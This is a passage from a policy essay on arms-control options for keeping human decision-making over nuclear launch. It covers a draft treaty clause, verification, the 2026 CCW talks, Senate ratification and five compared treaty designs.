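Mutual restraint is now possible, but it still takes some trust. A state should comply if it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is at least 2/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty. This threshold is two-thirds for a penalty of 2 and one-half for a penalty of 3. These figures assume that other states always discover a breach. If they would discover only one in ten, a penalty of 3 has an expected value of 0.3, which is less than the gain of 1 from a breach, and both states are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

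The United States, Britain and France have little of this fear, because their submarines already make automation a poor choice. A treaty would benefit them mostly by restraining others. It could do more for India and Pakistan, whose restraint probably depends on what each expects of the other.

Drafters can make sure that no state is bound before its rivals are. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force. This condition protects each of the 44 from being bound alone, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty.

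The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, bound its parties only toward one another, and many reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy broke it. A similar right would suit an agreement on nuclear launch badly. If one country automated its launch systems because another had, a mistaken launch could endanger countries that had kept the agreement.

A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use also does nothing about the fear of losing one's command system in the first minutes of a war. In a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief and fellow member of an unofficial US-China dialogue, proposes supplementing the 2024 affirmation with a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3. This pledge addresses the motive for automating more directly than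 a rule on launch does. It would be hard to keep, because spies who break into a network to read it could often disrupt it too, and the victim cannot tell which they intended.

### Writing the duty down

Proposals differ greatly in how much they would ban. Greene wants the nuclear powers to outlaw even research and development on semiautonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons that use AI. The ban would cover laboratories, where work on a forbidden launch system could look much like work on a permitted warning aid. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. Sun would instead have China and the United States break nuclear operations into steps, look for the risks in each, and agree on red lines.

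The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* finds that few studies cover the full range of systems that influence nuclear decisions, and that no current model can capture how the whole nuclear enterprise would behave in a real crisis. Negotiators would struggle to list the systems a broad duty covers because their own experts have not mapped them.

A narrow duty avoids much of this trouble. An operative clause might read:

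> 1. No Party shall launch a nuclear weapon, or cause one to explode, unless an authorized person has decided to do so after the events that prompt the use.
> 2. No Party shall build, test or keep equipment that can issue a valid launch order, or launch a nuclear weapon, without such a decision.
> 3. Nothing in this article restricts equipment that can only prevent or stop a launch, or the normal working of a weapon after a person has ordered its launch.

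The clause does not mention AI because an automatic launch system built from 1980s electronics would be just as unacceptable. Omitting the term also answers part of Russia's complaint that nobody has agreed on what "AI" means. The clause exempts a weapon's normal operation because a warhead's fuze detonates it without a human decision at that moment, so a ban on automatic detonation without this exception would outlaw every nuclear missile in service.

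This wording is hard to apply to delegated launch authority. The clause allows a Soviet-style reserve command post because its officers decide after nuclear explosions have occurred. If a computer issues the order instead, the launch is a breach because the only human decision came before the explosions. The state would already have broken the treaty by building the system, even if it was never switched on.

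The words "after the events" are a problem for Britain, where the prime minister writes the letter of last resort in peacetime. If the letter tells a submarine commander to retaliate, the commander arguably still decides to launch by judging that the government is gone and that the letter now applies. A lawyer defending a dead hand would ask how this differs from a computer that checks the same conditions, and the best answer is that the commander can refuse.

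Suppose a president receives a warning of attack. Software has discarded some missile tracks, scored the others and put one strike option at the top of the screen beside a countdown. The president approves that option after 20 seconds. The clause permits this too, since a person with authority decided after the warning. Critics who fear that a treaty would legitimize all automation short of launch have cases like this in mind, and they are right about this wording.

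Negotiators could require that the person deciding whether to launch also receive warning data the software has not filtered. This specific requirement would help in a false alarm caused by the software. But rivals could hardly check compliance, and a country with half a minute's warning might refuse to sign.

The 1972 interim agreement from the first SALT talks left a similar gap. It froze missile launchers but did not limit warheads, and over the following years both superpowers fitted many of their missiles with several warheads each. The United States had started before the agreement was signed, so the agreement did not cause the buildup, but it left the main competition unrestricted while both governments took credit for arms control.

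### Noticing a breach

Signing a treaty would not make launch computers easier to observe. But the draft clause limits what launch equipment can do, whatever software it runs, so inspectors would at least not need to determine which systems use AI. Kahl raises that difficulty with limits on military AI in general.

A treaty can, however, make suspicions easier to pursue. The ABM Treaty barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to verify compliance, and from deliberately hiding things from them. The two governments also set up a standing commission where either could raise doubts in private. A declaration alone gives governments no agreed place to raise them.

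The Arms Control Association wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits of their safeguards. It also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A state could hide a violation by lying in its own reports. But if a treaty required honest reports, a false one would itself be a breach. Other governments might then be able to prove a violation with one leaked document, even if they never found the AI system itself.

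### Whether the governments would agree

The latest test of states' willingness to accept binding rules on military autonomy came in November 2026, when parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to review it. They discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, a much wider class than automated nuclear launch. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the committees proposed a draft protocol by 2028 instead.

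Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will spend two years drafting an "instrument", and that governments will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

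The US and Russian refusal to accept a binding rule on autonomous weapons is fairly weak evidence that they would also refuse one on nuclear launch. Both want to be free to develop autonomous weapons for the battlefield, but neither is publicly known to want a machine that launches nuclear missiles, so they would give up much less by accepting a nuclear rule. However, the delegates in Geneva could agree to write a text but not to make it law, which suggests that a nuclear treaty would meet resistance too. A small group of nuclear powers could negotiate outside the UN, but it would still need every member's consent.

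AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily in 2024 because neither would ever have let AI make launch decisions. If so, a treaty covering only those decisions should be easy to reach and would change little. The argument is persuasive for leaders of secure states in peacetime, but less so for a leader who expects to be killed in the first strike, the problem Soviet planners had in mind when they discussed an automatic mode for Perimeter.

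A 2023 Lawfare article described another obstacle. The United States had already made its own promise, so it had nothing left to concede to China, and Beijing may have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Xi accepted the principle a year later, so the obstacle was not permanent. The article also predicted that, without a crisis, governments would get no further than unilateral steps and cooperation in small groups, and so far they have not.

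In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart an official dialogue on AI after a two-year gap, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a separate issue from nuclear command. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai thought red lines in nuclear command were among the narrow topics suitable for discussion, but warned that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Sun, too, would rather deepen the existing consensus than rush into substantive military talks.

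Camp and Bachman (2025) note in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the United States and China also disagree about the role of the United Nations in governing AI. The Arms Control Association judged that, by September 2026, the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons.

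If negotiators did produce a treaty, it would need 67 votes in a full US Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty won only 48 votes in 1999. A narrow ban on automatic launch might win broad support, since a Republican-led committee has already put one in its defense bill. It would be much harder to win approval for foreign inspection of American command posts.

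A president can avoid the Senate vote by concluding an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law as a treaty does. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars any action obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with authority from Congress. President Nixon took the SALT interim agreement to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution.

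A president could say that a ban on automatic launch is not militarily significant, because the United States has no such system and says it does not want one. A senator who agreed with Lowther and McGiffin that the country needs a dead hand would disagree, and could try to block funding to carry out the agreement.

### Five designs compared

The exit terms for the last two designs are suggestions, taken from treaties already in force.

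| Design | Parties | Wording | Checking | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P5 joint statement** | The five recognized nuclear powers | One sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | At will |
| **US-China political accord** | Two | Human decision, and no AI interference with the other's NC3 | Expert talks and notice of exercises | At will |
| **Executive agreement modeled on Incidents at Sea** | Two at first | Rules of conduct and messages about malfunctions | Yearly meetings of officers | Six months' notice |
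| **NPT-linked protocol** | The five recognized nuclear powers | The draft clause | Reports to treaty conferences | Three months' notice |
| **Treaty among all nine** | Open to every state | The draft clause | National intelligence and a standing commission | One year's notice |

The five recognized nuclear powers could issue a joint statement within weeks. Sun wants China and the United States to encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt their principle, and then take it to the United Nations. The main gain would be a Russian promise about the future, since Russia's 2026 report only described current practice. The statement would create no legal duty and would leave the same questions open as the Lima sentence did.

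Most current American proposals seek an understanding with China rather than a legally binding agreement. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants Trump to reaffirm human control and move discussions to the working level, where experts could define what that control means in practice. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a continuing exchange over any negotiation. Kahl offers the most detailed list. He would have the two countries notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled forces, share their principles for testing such systems but not the code, and agree on ways to verify that a message from the other side's leaders is genuine. In a crisis, a convincing AI fake could mislead people in nuclear command even if they did everything else right.

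Several of these measures would fit an executive agreement modeled on Incidents at Sea. The American and Soviet navies began negotiating that agreement in October 1971, and the US Navy secretary signed it in May 1972 without a Senate vote. It renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice. Under a nuclear version, officers could meet each year to review false alarms and software failures. Because it would not limit weapons, it should not need congressional approval under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. But rivals cannot observe each other's launch systems as captains observe each other's ships, so such an agreement is better suited to notices and crisis messages than to the central promise.

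A protocol linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could commit nuclear powers to keeping autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, is a precedent. All five recognized nuclear powers have ratified a protocol to it that legally binds them not to use nuclear weapons against its members. This shows they can all accept the same binding text, although they attached statements of their own. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea says it has left. The new protocol would therefore not cover the rivalry between India and Pakistan, where a shared duty might matter most.

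Greene would begin with talks among the United States, Russia and China and then widen them. A treaty covering all nine nuclear-armed states would have a precedent, since all nine already belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. North Korea joined it in 2009. Because the ban applies to every member, Israel could ratify the treaty without admitting that it had nuclear weapons. A treaty on human control could likewise bind all states in the same words. The Outer Space Treaty also has no supreme-interests clause, and it requires a year's notice of withdrawal. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none.

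The comparison with the Outer Space Treaty is limited because hardly anyone wanted bombs in orbit, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control. North Korea joined that treaty shortly before launching a rocket that it said carried a satellite, probably to make the launch look lawful. It would gain nothing comparable from renouncing the automatic strike that its 2022 law threatens. A treaty among the other eight nuclear powers would still be worth having, because North Korea's refusal would give most of them little reason to automate.

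The Outer Space Treaty had a loophole too. In November 1967, a few weeks after it took effect, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disclosed that the Soviet Union appeared to be developing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. He said this would not violate the treaty, and the Soviet Union later deployed the system. States would look for similar loopholes in the draft clause on launch, most likely over what counts as a person's decision.

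### Do declarations lead to treaties or replace them?

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began in 1963, when the American and Soviet governments each said they did not intend to station such weapons in space. That October the UN General Assembly welcomed their statements and called on all states to refrain from doing so. The binding treaty followed a little over three years later. Resolution 80/23 of 2025 also builds on a statement by two rivals, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it, whereas both superpowers supported the 1963 resolution.

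Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons also preceded a treaty, by about two and a half years. But the 1991 withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons and the 1994 detargeting pledge never became treaties, and moratoria on nuclear testing have substituted for 30 years for a test ban that is not in force. A handful of remembered cases cannot show how often declarations lead to treaties, but they do show that declarations neither always lead to treaties nor always prevent them.

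Declarations can replace treaties because a government that has already promised human control can present further demands as unnecessary. In 2025 the United States, Britain and France restated that promise but voted against even discussing the subject at the next session.

Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law can be a step toward hard law, though they think it is often worth having for its own sake. In his reply to Sisson, Sun expects shared principles and unofficial dialogues to lay the groundwork for binding arrangements over time. They might do this by settling definitions, a slow task that governments can begin without committing themselves. Negotiators could also borrow some wording from the instrument on autonomous weapons due in 2028, even though it will not cover nuclear arms.

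Nuclear powers that had renounced orbital or biological weapons also wanted treaties banning those weapons and helped to write them. Both superpowers submitted drafts on outer space in 1966, and Britain submitted one on biological weapons in 1969, before Nixon's announcement. So far, no nuclear-armed state appears to have proposed a treaty text on who, or what, may launch a nuclear weapon.
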